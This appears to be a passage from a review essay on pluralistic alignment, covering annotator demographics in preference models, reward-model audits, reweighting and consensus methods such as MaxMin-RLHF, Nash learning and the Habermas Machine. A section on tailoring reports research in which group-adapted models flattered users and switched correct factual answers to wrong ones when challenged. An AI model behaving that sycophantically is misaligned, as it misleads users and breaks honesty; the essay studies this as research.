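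Different groups seem to prefer different chatbots. *Unpacking Human Preference for LLMs* (2026) reports how far a model's rank within a group was from its overall rank.

Model rankings differed by an average of 2.8 places across age groups, compared with 1.5 across political affiliations and 1.3 across ethnic groups. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, for example, ranked higher among older people. Rankings from small groups vary partly by chance, and a difference between group rankings doesn't show how well age predicts one person's choice.

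In *Abstract Priorities, Concrete Rewards*, Chen, Zheng and Zhu (2026) tested whether background helps predict individual judgements, using the ratings that 1,396 PRISM participants gave to different models' answers to the same prompt. A pooled model, which used information about the answers but not the participants, correctly predicted which of two answers a person rated higher 65.8% of the time. Adding people's demographics and their experience with language models lowered accuracy by 0.55 percentage points. With this extra information, the model probably learned patterns that didn't hold for new people. Because the researchers added demographics and experience together, the result doesn't show the effect of demographics alone.

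Other personal information did little better. The largest gain, 0.13 points, came both from people's written comments on their other conversations and from their past ratings of particular models. Replacing the pooled model with a more flexible one, without any personal information, added 1.11 points. Weights learned from each person's other conversations improved predictions of how high their ratings would be, but not of which answer they would prefer.

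Although these gains are small, Chen and colleagues found stable differences between people, especially in how much they valued longer answers. But participants had a median of only six conversations each, too few to estimate one person's tastes reliably. PRISM's answers were also short and came from 2023 models, so background might matter more when answers differ more.

PRISM-X tested whether background helps a model write answers that people like. Models whose prompts described only the participant's demographics, such as age, gender and employment, received an average rating of 52 out of 100. Models that also received a summary of the participant's past preferences averaged 59, about the same as the generic model, and the model with learned personal vectors averaged 65. When participants chose among the first answers to a prompt, the odds of choosing a model with personal information in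 its prompt were 20% lower than for the generic model.

Kirk and colleagues attribute much of this penalty to length. The prompted models' first answers averaged 262 characters, compared with 306 for the generic model, and people tended to choose longer answers. After the researchers adjusted for length, people were no longer significantly less likely to choose the prompted models. The experiment therefore doesn't show that knowing someone's background makes answers worse, but it gives no sign that a demographic description alone makes them better.

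## Whether a preference model should be given background or position

Background predicts little about any one annotator, but a developer may still have reasons to record it or to show it to a preference model. The usual argument has three premises:

1. Some disagreement follows annotators' background or their position, which is their stated view on a matter or their relation to it.
2. A model that can't see this serves whoever is most numerous among the annotators.
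3. A model that can see it lets the designers compare groups and decide how much each should count.

Suppose 10% of annotators belong to a religious minority, and a comment makes a joke about that religion. Of the members, 80% find the comment offensive, and so do 30% of everyone else. A model that receives only the text learns the pooled share,

0.1 × 0.8 + 0.9 × 0.3 = 0.35,

and the majority label is "not offensive". A model that also receives each annotator's religion can learn the 80% and the 30% separately.

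### Does disagreement follow background or position?

The main objection to the first premise is that most disagreement occurs within groups, and that a person's past judgements are usually a better guide than their background. But a group may differ from others mainly on the few texts that concern it, so religion could be useless on a thousand other comments and still matter a great deal for this one. Developers also can't tell from past judgements that a model serves one group badly unless they know who belongs to it.

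An annotator's position depends on the text they are judging, while their background is the same for every text. For example, a Muslim annotator's religion is part of their position when the text is about Islam, but only part of their background when it is about football.

Fleisig, Abebe and Klein (2023), in *When the Majority is Wrong*, built a classifier of offensive comments around this relation. One part identifies the groups a comment might harm. The other predicts how a given annotator will rate the comment from 0 to 4, using the text, the annotator's demographics and their answers to a short survey on topics such as whether toxic comments online are a problem. Together, the two parts predict how members of those groups will rate the comment.

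The researchers used the same data as the jury learning study. The table shows the average error in predicting one person's rating.

| Information about the annotator | Error |
|---|---|
| None | 0.88 |
| Demographics | 0.79 |
| Survey answers | 0.79 |
| Both | 0.69 |

When annotators rated comments about their own group, using both their demographics and their survey answers lowered the prediction error from 0.89 to 0.73 for individual ratings, and from 0.76 to 0.59 for the group's average. Survey answers helped as much as demographics, and combining them helped more than using either alone.

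As with other detailed profiles, some of this improvement may come from the model recognising individual annotators. Fewer than 9% of the combinations of demographic and survey answers were shared by more than one annotator, and most people in the test set had probably also supplied training ratings. The part that identifies groups got them exactly right for 58 of the 100 comments that the researchers checked by hand, and at least partly right for 81.

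### Who benefits if the model can't see the groups?

Under the second premise, the mix of annotators is at fault, but a preference model's values also come from the language model it is built on. In *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining*, Christian, Thompson and colleagues (2026) trained preference models on identical comparisons, starting from either Llama or Gemma. They then had the models score one-word answers to the question of what is the greatest thing ever. The models built on Llama gave relatively high scores to words about individual freedom and achievement, while those built on Gemma gave them to words about love and relationships.

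This gap narrowed during training but remained after about 77,000 comparisons. It took roughly 100,000 to mostly close it, and even that many didn't close a similar gap between models built on Qwen and the other two. A developer could therefore balance the annotators perfectly and still get a model with a slant that didn't come from any of them.

This objection weakens the premise's account of the cause, but it gives developers more reason to check which groups a model favours. A model that receives no background still favours some groups. Occhipinti and colleagues found that, without a demographic profile in the prompt, nearly all the language models they used as judges matched white annotators better than Black or Asian ones, and all the models matched college-educated annotators best.

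Another objection is that developers should simply recruit representative annotators. That would correct a pool with too few members of a minority, but if the minority in the example makes up 10% of the population, a representative pool would still produce the vote of 35%. Whether this is a problem depends on whether the minority's judgements should carry more weight than its share of the population.

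### Seeing the groups and weighing them

The designers can weigh groups sensibly only if they have an accurate picture of each group's views, and a model may give them a stereotype instead. The instruction-tuned models that Occhipinti and colleagues used as judges overestimated how offensive Black annotators found comments. Asian annotators gave lower politeness ratings than average, but the models gave higher ratings when told to answer as an Asian annotator. Larger models were no better at using annotator profiles.

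Prompting a general language model to answer as a member of a group is different from training a preference model on votes by real members of that group. A developer who trains on votes can test the model's predictions on votes left out of training. Prompting may still be good enough for some purposes. *Demographic Pluralism* (2026) reports that combining answers from several demographic personas brought a model's predictions closer to the spread of opinion in a population. That doesn't require each persona to represent its group accurately.

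Even accurate predictions don't settle how much each group should count, as *Pluralistic Alignment in Large Language Models* (2026) points out. In the example, if the members' judgements have a total weight of w, the share who find the joke offensive is

0.8w + 0.3(1 − w) = 0.3 + 0.5w.

Weighting the two groups by size (w = 0.1) gives 35%, weighting them equally (w = 0.5) gives 55%, and counting only the members (w = 1) gives 80%. The label changes once w exceeds 0.4. The third premise is therefore a good argument for making the groups visible, but it doesn't support any particular weight.

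### Auditing, reweighting and tailoring

People who disagree about conditioning often have different uses in mind.

| Use | Whose background or position the developer needs | Does the finished model need it? |
|---|---|---|
| Auditing whose views a preference model favours | People who supply test judgements | No |
| Reweighting groups during training | Annotators in the training data | No |
| Tailoring answers to a user's presumed group | Each user | Yes |

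A developer can audit a preference model, or give a group's votes more weight, and still offer every user the same chatbot. Someone may reasonably object to a chatbot that guesses a user's religion and answers accordingly, but that is an objection to tailoring, which neither practice requires.

### An audit of preference models

*Reward Model Perspectives* (Elle, 2025) audited seven openly available preference models, using conversations from PRISM and 493 opinion questions that the Pew Research Center had put to Americans. Each model scored every possible answer to a question, and Elle turned the scores into probabilities, so three answers with scores of 2, 1 and 0 would get 67%, 24% and 9%. Elle then compared these probabilities with the answers of 60 demographic groups, on a scale where 1 is a perfect match.

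The models' overall match with PRISM's participants ranged from 0.732 to 0.930, but they differed less in which groups they matched best. On the Pew questions, their rankings of the groups had an average correlation of 0.67, and the best-matched people were Southerners with less formal education. The rankings agreed most closely when Elle compared income groups (0.91) and much less for ethnic groups (0.30).

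This seems to conflict with Occhipinti and colleagues' finding that language models match college-educated annotators best. The two studies used different models and tasks, but the measure may also explain part of the difference. A preference model that gives all the answers similar scores predicts an almost even split, so it best matches the most divided groups. Occhipinti and colleagues checked for this problem. Elle's result is good evidence that preference models share a pattern, but weaker evidence that they favour Southerners' opinions.

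Elle also described a group in the prompt to test whether the models would then match that group better. Most did not. Existing preference models therefore don't seem able to use background they weren't trained on.

An audit can also check for stereotypes. One of Elle's models preferred stereotyped sentences about every group tested, while others had no clear preference. Elle collected most of the data in 2024. *Better Reward Models Are Not Always Less Biased* (2026) reports a different pattern in leading open models, which avoided racial and religious stereotypes but preferred gender and occupational ones. These tendencies partly cancelled out in the overall score, so a developer has to check each kind of stereotype separately.

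### Giving some votes more weight

To make the religious minority count for half, a developer can multiply each member's contribution to the training loss by 0.5 / 0.1 = 5, and everyone else's by 0.5 / 0.9 ≈ 0.56. This makes the result less precise. The usual formula for the effective number of votes is

(sum of weights)² / (sum of squared weights),

which gives 360 for 1,000 votes weighted this way. If the minority's 100 votes came from only five people, those five would supply half the training signal. Recruiting more members is safer than multiplying the votes of a few.

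*Adaptive Pluralistic Alignment* (2026) proposes using a jury of personal preference models to rank a trained model's candidate answers, and a voting rule to pick one. The developer could choose the jury so that every sufficiently large group influences the choice, without tailoring the answer to the user's group.

Fleisig and colleagues give two reasons for paying special attention to the people a text is about: they would suffer the harm, and they probably know the most about it. In Coyne's terms, the first reason suggests treating their judgments as authority, and the second suggests treating them as evidence. These reasons can lead to different annotator panels. An experienced moderator from outside the group may deserve more weight than a member who has never met the insult before if the aim is to draw on knowledge, but the moderator's expertise doesn't matter if the harm gives people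 a right to decide.

Several groups may also have a stake. Fleisig and colleagues acknowledge that their method has trouble with texts that accuse one group of hurting another. Removing comments from a platform also affects the people who wrote them.

Holding a stated view is a worse reason to give an annotator extra weight than being affected by the comments. If a developer counts twice the votes of annotators who worry about toxic comments, more comments will probably be labelled "offensive", but only because the developer favoured people likely to choose that label. Belonging to the group a comment is about is a reason for extra weight that doesn't depend on how the person votes. Stated views are still useful for predicting judgements and for checking whether a model favours one side.

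### When the affected group is divided

Chance, Pattichis and colleagues (2026), in *IYKYK (But AI Doesn't)*, asked members of three communities about slurs that some members have reclaimed and use with pride or affection. For each slur, six to nine people judged 100 posts. One question was whether a moderation system should report the post as hate speech if its author belonged to the community. Agreement was only 0.17 to 0.20 by Krippendorff's alpha, which, like kappa, corrects for chance.

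An earlier study, *Harmful Speech Detection by Language Models Exhibits Gender-Queer Dialect Bias* (Dorn, Morstatter and colleagues, 2024), found much more agreement. Six transgender and non-binary annotators judged posts containing LGBTQ slurs. When they assumed that a post's author belonged to the group the slur refers to, two annotators agreed 83% of the time.

The instructions may explain much of the difference. Dorn and colleagues gave their annotators a detailed definition of harm that depended partly on who was speaking, while Chance and colleagues asked for people's own opinions and gave no training. Both samples were also small and unrepresentative. But Chance and colleagues' interviews suggest that members' personal histories with a word affect how they judge it, so some of the disagreement is probably real.

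If a developer takes the majority view within the group, the original problem recurs there. Dorn and colleagues note that it is unclear how many members must object before a use counts as harmful. Dividing the group further, by age for instance, raises the same question about each smaller group.

Fleisig and colleagues propose predicting the variance among members' ratings as well as the average, and sending comments that divide members to human moderators. Their model reduced the error in predicted variance from 1.69 to 1.22, but its predictions are still rough. A moderator who knows that members disagree must then decide. This seems better than hiding the disagreement, but the group itself hasn't reached a decision.

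### Tailoring and sycophancy

Tailoring can change more than the opinions a model expresses. Zhao, Xiao and colleagues (2026), in *Group Alignment-Induced Sycophancy*, adapted four language models to 13 American groups defined by politics, gender, education, income or marital status. They used three methods, producing 156 versions. One method named the group in the prompt. The other two used either imitation or DPO to train the model on replies that argued for the group's most common answers to Pew questions.

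On average, a model's preferred answer to a new question matched the group's most common answer 40% of the time. DPO raised this to 47%, but a prompt raised it only to 41%. Some groups gained more than others from the same amount of DPO training.

| Group | Before training | After DPO |
|---|---|---|
| Democrats | 40% | 53% |
| Republicans | 35% | 42% |
| Women | 39% | 48% |
| Men | 41% | 44% |

They then tested the models for sycophancy, the tendency to please users at the expense of accuracy or honest criticism. The test questions didn't mention the user's group. In one test, people described personal conflicts in which readers had judged them to be in the wrong. Models trained on Democrats' answers affirmed these people about 0.3 points more on a five-point scale than models trained on Republicans' answers did.

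In another test, the user challenged the model's answer to a factual question. The versions trained on Democrats' answers changed a correct answer to a wrong one on 10% of questions, and those trained on Republicans' answers did so on 13%. Neither training set contained these questions, so adapting a model to a group's opinions can also affect how often it abandons a correct answer when challenged.

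The changes went in different directions, so averaging the seven measures would have hidden about half of the change. Not all of them were sycophancy. Zhao and colleagues note that a model trained on one group's opinions about work and family may judge a family conflict differently without trying to please anyone. They also trained each version only once, so some of the differences may be due to chance.

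Tailoring also causes problems when the model has to guess the user's group. *Reading Between the Prompts* (2025) reports that language models infer users' demographics from stereotypical cues and, for some groups, keep the inference even after the user states a different identity. *Prioritize Economy or Climate Action?* (2025) warns that such inference reduces people to "feature vectors" and could help a model persuade them. If the user states a preference, the model doesn't have to guess, but it may still flatter them.

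### Privacy and the choice of groups

Auditing and reweighting avoid guessing about users, but they still require sensitive data that could identify annotators. Fleisig and colleagues found that three items (race, social media use and the person's view of toxic comments) predicted ratings about as well as the full set of demographics. Asking fewer questions reduces the risk but doesn't remove it, since people in a minority persecuted by their government may not be safe identifying themselves at all.

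Somebody also has to decide which groups to record. Zhao and colleagues left out people who leaned towards neither party and combined divorced, separated and widowed people into one group. These choices were practical, because small groups give unreliable results. But an audit can't reveal poor service to a group that nobody recorded. *Pluralistic Alignment in Large Language Models* recommends reporting who sets the limits on what a model may express and whether those limits suppress some populations more than others. Developers could also report the list of groups and their weights, so that people missing from the list can object.

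### Four cases

With a reclaimed slur, the annotator's position matters, and a developer has good reason to check judgements from members of the targeted group separately and perhaps give them extra weight. But information about the author may be more useful to the model than information about the annotators. Dorn and colleagues' annotators called 15.5% of uses harmful when the author belonged to the group and 82.4% when the author did not. The preference model should receive the author's identity when it is clear from the conversation, but guessing it from the author's style would bring back the problem of stereotypes.

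Raising income tax would affect almost everyone, so being affected doesn't single out one group of annotators for extra weight. Weighting annotators by their views on tax would amount to choosing the answer. An audit can still show whether a preference model scores arguments for higher taxes above equally good arguments against them. A chatbot shouldn't infer a user's party and argue that party's side, but it can reasonably help someone who asks for the best conservative case.

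Medical facts don't depend on who is asking. Antibiotics don't cure colds, and if many annotators in one group believe they do, giving that group more weight would make the model less accurate. Patients may know better than doctors whether an explanation is clear or frightening, so a developer could ask them about that separately. A user's age or pregnancy can change the right medical advice, and family income determines whether a Pell Grant is relevant. These are reasons to give the model facts about a person's situation, but not to have it guess their opinions.

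A preference for short answers is mostly personal taste, and a developer can learn it from the user's own choices or ask. Even if older people prefer shorter answers on average, a chatbot that guesses from age will be wrong about many of them. A setting for answer length would be right for anyone who uses it, and nobody would have to give their age.

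## Ways of training to a consensus

Users can each choose the answer length they like, but some of a model's behaviour has to be the same for everyone. Refusing to explain how to make a nerve agent protects people only if the model also refuses users who want the explanation. Even a chatbot with many personal settings needs defaults. OpenAI's *Collective alignment* (2025) accepts that no single set of behaviours will suit everyone, but seeks public input on the defaults because they are powerful.

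A single policy is also easier to check, because a developer who corrects a dangerous answer corrects it for every user. By contrast, the 156 versions that Zhao and colleagues produced didn't all respond alike when a user challenged them. Some disagreement is also simply error. If an annotator approves the wrong dose of a medicine, there is no need to train a separate model that recommends that dose.

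These are reasons to have one policy, but they don't determine what it should do. A developer can drop the minority's votes, as training on majority labels does, or look for an answer that most sides can accept. Suppose a town council asks a chatbot for a speech to read at a memorial service, and 80% of residents are religious. Speech X contains a prayer, and speech Y has a minute's silence instead. The table shows what each speech is worth to each group, on a scale from 0 to 1.

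| | Religious residents (80%) | Other residents (20%) | Average | Minimum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Speech X | 1.0 | 0.0 | 0.80 | 0.0 |
| Speech Y | 0.7 | 0.6 | 0.68 | 0.6 |

X wins the vote by 80 to 20 and has the higher average, but the other residents get nothing from it. Y is nobody's ideal speech, including the religious residents', but both groups could accept it.

### Raising the lowest reward

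*MaxMin-RLHF* (Chakraborty, Qiu and colleagues, 2024) trains a policy to help whichever group is worst off. The developer decides how many groups to look for and gives each one a preference model. An algorithm assigns every annotator to the group whose model makes that person's recorded choices most probable, then refits each model to its group's choices. It repeats both steps until the assignments stop changing. The method needs annotator identifiers but no demographic data.

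Training then maximises the lowest average reward of any group, minus the usual penalty for moving away from the starting model. In each round, the program finds the group with the lowest average and adjusts the policy to raise that average. In the memorial example, the minimum is 0.0 for X and 0.6 for Y, so the policy learns to write Y. However, each group's average covers all prompts, so a group can still get a low reward on one prompt if its rewards on others are high.

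Chakraborty and colleagues first tested the method with GPT-2 on film reviews. In the training data, 80% of the simulated preferences favoured positive reviews and 20% favoured short ones. Ordinary RLHF produced long, positive reviews, while the max-min policy produced short, positive ones. This was an easy test because each group was indifferent to what the other wanted, so a short, positive review satisfied both.

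In a larger test, GPT-4 simulated pairs of groups with different tastes and judged how often each trained policy beat the starting model by each group's standards. The win rates below are averages over three such pairs.

| Training | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Single reward, ten times as many annotators from A | 55.0% | 45.4% |
| Single reward, equal groups | 55.2% | 52.9% |
| Max-min | 56.6% | 57.2% |

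The max-min policy appears to have learned its rewards from equal groups, so the middle row is the fairer comparison. In that row, the max-min policy leads by about 4 points for group B and 1 point for group A, which are small differences for a test with only 50 prompts.

Max-min also depends on the zero point of each group's values, which can't be inferred from votes. Adding 1 to both of the non-religious residents' values doesn't change their choices, but X is now worth 1.0 to them and Y 1.6. The minimum becomes 1.0 for X and 0.7 for Y, so the rule picks X, the prayer. The developer has to choose a common zero point, for example by measuring each group's gain over the starting model's answers.

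The rule also doesn't account for group size. Suppose Y didn't exist, and the only alternative to X was a secular speech worth 0.0 to religious residents and 1.0 to the others. Apart from the penalty, the best max-min policy would write each speech half the time, although one group is four times as large. One could defend this split as treating the groups equally, but not as treating individual residents equally.

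*MPO* (2025) also objects that max-min training is unstable because it has to balance competing objectives, and that it takes a lot of compute because it trains several preference models. The paper proposes mixing preferences in a post-processing step that takes less compute.

### A policy that no other policy beats

Munos, Valko and colleagues (2023), in *Nash Learning from Human Feedback*, do without separate rewards for answers. Their preference model receives two answers at once and estimates the probability that a randomly chosen person prefers one to the other. They then look for the policy π that achieves

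max over π of (min over rival policies π′ of P(π preferred to π′)).

Such a policy wins at least half the time, on average, against any rival. Game theorists call it a Nash equilibrium because, if two players each submitted it and tried to win the vote, neither could gain by switching to another policy.

This approach is most useful when majorities form a cycle. Suppose a third of annotators rank three answers A, B, C, another third rank them B, C, A, and the rest rank them C, A, B. Two-thirds prefer A to B, two-thirds prefer B to C, and two-thirds prefer C to A. A policy that always writes A would lose to one that always writes C, and the same problem affects every fixed choice. The equilibrium is to write each answer a third of the time. Against a rival that always writes A, this policy's average win rate is

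(1/2 + 1/3 + 2/3) / 3 = 1/2,

because A ties with itself, B beats A a third of the time and C beats A two-thirds of the time.

A single reward makes the outcome depend on tiny differences in group size. If the first group grows to 34% and the others shrink to 33% each, A gets the highest reward, and a policy that only maximises reward produces only A. If the second group has the 34%, the policy produces only B. The Nash policy hardly changes in either case, producing two of the answers 34% of the time each and the third 32% of the time. Munos and colleagues show the same contrast with a slightly different cycle, and argue that the mixture fits a diverse population better.

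When one answer beats all the others, though, the Nash policy always produces it. It would include the prayer in every memorial speech, because 80% of residents prefer X to Y. Gölz and colleagues showed that Nash learning has the best possible worst-case guarantee for average utility, but the method gives a minority no special protection.

To find the equilibrium, Munos and colleagues have the current policy write one answer and a blend of the current and starting policies write another. The current policy's reward is the estimated probability that its answer wins. They prove that this procedure converges when the policy can set the probability of each answer separately, which a real language model can't do. *Proximal Point Nash Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) studies self-play with a more realistic kind of policy. Its analysis suggests that this training can be unstable, so the paper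 adds a stabilising step, proves that the new method converges with high probability and applies it to language models.

### Statements that divided people endorse

Another way to reach a consensus is to write something new for the people who disagree. Bakker, Chadwick and colleagues (2022), in *Fine-tuning language models to find agreement among humans with diverse preferences*, asked small groups in the UK to write their opinions on questions such as whether to lower speed limits. A language model with 70 billion parameters read a group's opinions and wrote 16 candidate statements. A preference model then used each person's written opinion to predict how much that person would agree with each candidate. The system chose the candidate with the highest value of

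W = (average of u^(1 − α))^(1 / (1 − α)),

where u is one person's predicted agreement and α measures how much the developer dislikes inequality. With α = 0, W is the ordinary average. As α grows, W approaches the minimum. In the memorial example, the choice switches from X to Y once α passes about 0.42, so a developer can favour Y without adopting a pure max-min rule.

More than 70% of the time, participants preferred the chosen statements to those of a model that had only instructions or a few examples. About half of the questions divided the group at first, and in 41% of those cases the system produced a statement that everyone at least somewhat agreed with. The statements also reflected the particular people in the group. When the researchers secretly left out some members' opinions, those members agreed with the statements less, by about half a point on a seven-point scale, although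 they rated the quality of the writing about the same.

Changing α made no reliable difference to the average or the lowest agreement. Bakker and colleagues think this is because statements chosen by average agreement already took minority views into account. If the model can find wording that suits nearly everyone, the choice of formula matters less than it did for the two speeches.

*AI can help humans find common ground in democratic deliberation* (Tessler, Bakker et al., 2024) develops this system into the Habermas Machine, named after the theorist Jürgen Habermas. It replaces the welfare formula with a simulated election. The preference model predicts how each participant would rank the candidate statements, and a ranked-choice voting rule picks the winner without letting near-identical statements split the vote. Participants rank several statements themselves, write criticisms of the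 winning one, and then rank a revised set.

The experiments involved 5,734 people in the UK. In 75 groups, one member acted as a human mediator and could earn a bonus for writing the statement the group liked best. Participants preferred the machine's statement to the mediator's 56% of the time. The mediators were trained amateurs. They also wrote shorter statements, but participants still endorsed the machine's more strongly after the researchers adjusted for length.

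Criticism improved the statements, and participants chose the revised version over the original 64% to 68% of the time. Criticism also gave minorities more influence. Minorities made up 29% of a divided group on average, and a computer analysis of the texts found that their opinions had a weight of 0.29 in the first statements and 0.36 in the revised ones.

People's own opinions also moved closer together. In one set of groups, the share that were unanimous rose from 23% to 39%. Agreement didn't increase among people who only read each other's opinions. However, the majority grew in about 30% of the initially divided discussions, while the minority grew in 20% to 26%. A statement can give the minority fair weight even if the discussion as a whole draws people towards the majority.

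In the Habermas Machine, one central model writes all the candidate statements, so they may leave out a participant's position. *Habermolt* (2026) gives each participant an AI representative that can add a statement when an important position is missing. The representatives then rank all the statements.

These systems write statements for a particular group rather than default answers for millions of users. A developer could use the same procedure to select training examples for a chatbot, but the experiments with the Habermas Machine didn't test this.

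### Agreeing on principles first

People who disagree about particular answers may still agree on general rules. In Constitutional AI, a method from Anthropic, a language model uses written principles, such as "Choose the response that is most respectful," to choose between answers. Its choices replace annotators' votes on which answer is less harmful.

Huang, Liao and colleagues (2024), in *Collective Constitutional AI*, let members of the public write the principles. They recruited 1,002 US adults, roughly representative by age, gender, income and region, who proposed statements and voted on one another's. After the researchers removed duplicates and unusable entries, 275 statements remained, with 38,252 votes. Software sorted the voters into two groups with similar voting patterns, and each statement received a score for group-aware consensus:

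score = (share of group 1 that agrees) × (share of group 2 that agrees).

This is a form of bridging, which means favouring statements that appeal to people who usually disagree. Suppose the groups contain 65% and 35% of the voters. If 86% of each group agrees with a statement, its score is 0.86 × 0.86 = 0.74. If everyone in the larger group agrees with another statement but only 60% of the smaller group does, overall support is still 86%, and the score falls to 0.60. The cut-off was 0.723, so only the first statement would pass. The researchers chose this cut-off to keep 95 ideas, the same number as in Anthropic's own constitution.

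About half of the ideas in the two constitutions overlapped. The public constitution put more emphasis on objectivity and on access for people with disabilities. The researchers trained one model on each constitution and kept everything else the same. The model trained on the public constitution showed less social bias in all nine categories of a standard test and was about as good as the other model at language, mathematics and helping users.

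It is less clear whether the model followed the public's principles, because Huang and colleagues had no direct measure of this. *C3AI* (2025) still described how closely such models follow a specific principle as an open question. Huang and colleagues also left the model to decide what to do when principles conflict. Agreement on principles may therefore only postpone the dispute, since two people can both support "be honest" and "be kind" and still disagree about how to criticise a friend's poem.

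*Alignment as Jurisprudence* (2026) objects that the process is still a kind of majority rule, because the principles most participants choose govern everyone. The group-aware score only partly addresses this objection. It protects a minority that votes as a bloc, but dissenters spread evenly across both groups lose as they would in an ordinary vote.

OpenAI started instead from its existing rules, the Model Spec. About 1,000 people in 19 countries ranked four answers to each of several prompts, and a reasoning model ranked the same answers according to the Spec. People agreed with the model about 80% of the time. Disagreements were concentrated in political content, sexual or graphic content, and criticism of pseudoscience and conspiracy theories. The 80% may overstate support for the written rules, since the reasoning model had been trained on human preferences and could have relied on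 them where the Spec was vague.

After an internal review, OpenAI adopted some of the changes that the differences suggested, postponed others and rejected the rest. It concentrated on preferences that participants shared and left disagreement among them to future research. It didn't ask the participants whether the final proposals matched what they meant. OpenAI's *Our approach to the Model Spec* says the company is still investing in collective alignment. *Bringing AI participation down to scale* (Moats and Ganguly, 2025) reviews ten earlier participation projects that OpenAI had funded and calls for alternative forms of participation, perhaps from outside the technology industry.

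### Equal approval on political questions

A principle such as "be balanced" doesn't specify what balance means when a user asks about abortion or gun control. *A Practical Definition of Political Neutrality for AI* (Stray, 2025) proposes a test called maximum equal approval, under which the best answer is one that as many people as possible on each side say fairly includes their view, with the same percentage approving on both sides. Stray rejects training a model to have no effect on people's opinions, because such a model would have to hide good arguments.

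*Political Neutrality as Balanced Approval* (Stray, Yang and colleagues, 2026) made the definition precise. Let s₁ and s₂ be the two sides' approval of an answer. The rule discards any answer if another has higher approval from one side and at least as much from the other. It then picks the remaining answer with the smallest gap |s₁ − s₂|.

| Answer | Approval, side 1 | Approval, side 2 | Result |
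|---|---|---|---|
| P | 90% | 40% | Gap of 50 points |
| Q | 75% | 72% | Gap of 3 points, chosen |
| R | 60% | 60% | Discarded, because both sides prefer Q |

Strict equality can work badly when there are few answers to choose from. If one answer had approval of 90% from one side and 70% from the other, and a second had 69% and 72%, the rule would pick the second, even though the first side's approval would be 21 points lower and the other's only 2 points higher. Max-min would pick the first, because its lower figure is 70% rather than 69%. Stray and colleagues found that other ways of measuring balance gave similar results in their own data.

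In one study, 7,434 Americans judged 1,600 answers to questions on 20 divisive issues. Each participant stated a position on four issues and rated one answer on each. Every issue had an answer that won high approval from both sides. This was most often a balanced answer, which gave each side a short paragraph and ended by acknowledging the trade-offs. The two sides' approval of these balanced answers differed by less than 5% on average. Participants rated them less than 10% below answers that simply took their own side.

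The result is encouraging because it suggests that people can approve of the same answer without agreeing about the issue. Each answer had only about 19 ratings, so the findings about types of answer are more reliable than those about individual answers. Approval also doesn't show that an answer is accurate, so Stray and colleagues chose questions about values, such as whether to tax carbon, and avoided factual ones, such as whether the climate is changing.

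Fisher, Appel and colleagues (2025) argue in *Political Neutrality in AI Is Impossible* that true neutrality is neither feasible nor always desirable, and that developers can only approximate it. Maximum equal approval is compatible with this view because it measures how people on two sides respond and doesn't require a value-free position.

### Which fairness conditions can hold together

It would be convenient if one rule could satisfy every reasonable idea of fairness. In 1951 the economist Kenneth Arrow proved that this is impossible for rules that turn people's rankings of three or more options into one collective ranking. No such rule can always meet all of these conditions:

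- If everyone prefers A to B, the collective ranking puts A above B.
- The collective order of A and B depends only on how people rank those two.
- No single person's ranking always decides the result.

Qiu (2024), in *Representative Social Choice*, proves similar impossibility theorems for decisions based on a sample of people and issues. Developers make decisions of this kind.

Each consensus method therefore has a drawback. The standard reward follows the Borda count, so adding answer C can change the order of A and B. Nash learning avoids a collective ranking by choosing answers at random from a mixture. Averages and max-min need a common scale, which votes don't provide. *Can AI Mediation Improve Democratic Deliberation?* (Tessler, Evans and colleagues, 2026) warns that people could exploit such a scale by exaggerating. This is a reason to use rankings, as the Habermas Machine does,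 but Arrow's theorem applies to them.

Collective Constitutional AI may not avoid the problem, even though it uses votes on separate statements. The software forms the groups from the votes on all the statements, so new votes on one principle could move people between groups and change the score of another.

### Predicting differences before combining them

Modelling disagreement and seeking consensus can look like rival aims, but most of these methods do both, one after the other.

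| Method | What the developer estimates | How the method then chooses |
|---|---|---|
| MaxMin-RLHF | Each group's reward | Highest minimum |
| Nash learning | The vote between any two answers | No rival wins a majority |
| Habermas Machine | Each participant's ranking | Simulated election |
| Collective Constitutional AI | Which people vote alike | Agreement across groups |
| Maximum equal approval | Approval on each side | Smallest gap, after discarding inferior answers |

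Nash learning needs the least information, because vote shares are enough, and the Habermas Machine needs the most. The Habermas Machine seems to work because it predicts how individuals differ. When the researchers tested the system with parts removed, they found that the simulated election contributed most to participants' endorsement of the statements.

Because the two steps were separate, Bakker and colleagues could change how much weight the system gave to the least satisfied person without retraining it. A developer could also show the public the results of applying several rules to the same predictions.

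The disadvantage is that errors in the predictions carry over into the consensus. Tessler and colleagues warn that a model may be worse at predicting the preferences of people who write in non-standard English. An election that gives every participant one vote isn't fair to those whose votes the model gets wrong. Tessler and colleagues suggest letting participants see and correct the predictions. Training on the right data also helps, since the Habermas Machine's small preference model did better than a much larger general model, Gemini 1.5 Pro.

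### Vague compromises

Rewarding agreement might encourage vagueness, because few people have a reason to object to a vague statement. Tessler and colleagues accept that seeking endorsement from very large groups could produce "short, bland statements that say little of substance". For groups of about five, however, outside judges found the Habermas Machine's statements more informative than those of human mediators. For 1,000 people, the researchers propose starting with 100 groups of ten and then combining the groups' statements ten at a time, so that participants can check each stage, but they have not yet shown that this works.

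*The Deliberative Deficit* (2026) questions whether the agreement is real, because participants' rankings can't show whether they reasoned their way to common ground or the model merely found wording that everyone could accept. *Accountable Human-AI Deliberation with LLMs* (2026) reports Volpe's related argument that Habermas himself did not treat consensus as the goal of deliberation. These are serious objections to using the machine in place of a citizens' assembly, but they matter less for a chatbot's default answer, which people can accept without having reasoned together.

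A developer can also avoid vagueness by keeping the disagreement in the answer. The balanced political answers did this by stating each side's case. *AI-Enhanced Deliberative Democracy and the Future of the Collective Will* (2025) describes a method that produces several statements to represent a group's different views, instead of one for everybody. Including several views doesn't help when the model has to act, for instance by complying with a request or refusing it.

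### How the groups are drawn

The results of methods that balance groups depend on how the developer defines the groups. A principle that 86% of each of two groups supports scores 0.86² = 0.74 and enters the public constitution. If the software had divided the same voters into three groups, each with 86% support, the same votes would have produced a score of 0.86³ = 0.64, and the principle would have failed. MaxMin-RLHF does not protect a small group with unusual preferences if the developer looks for too few groups and the algorithm merges it with a larger one.

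The Habermas Machine avoids the problem by predicting each person's ranking separately, though this is harder with millions of users than with five. Maximum equal approval makes the division easier to inspect, because each person chooses a side by answering a published question, but the wording of the question still matters. On abortion, Stray and colleagues grouped people who would allow it in all cases with those who would allow it in most. An answer could get high approval from that side as a whole while most of its stricter members reject it. A developer can look for such cases by repeating the analysis with different groupings and checking whether the same answer wins.

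## How a community's judgement differs from a set of annotators' ratings

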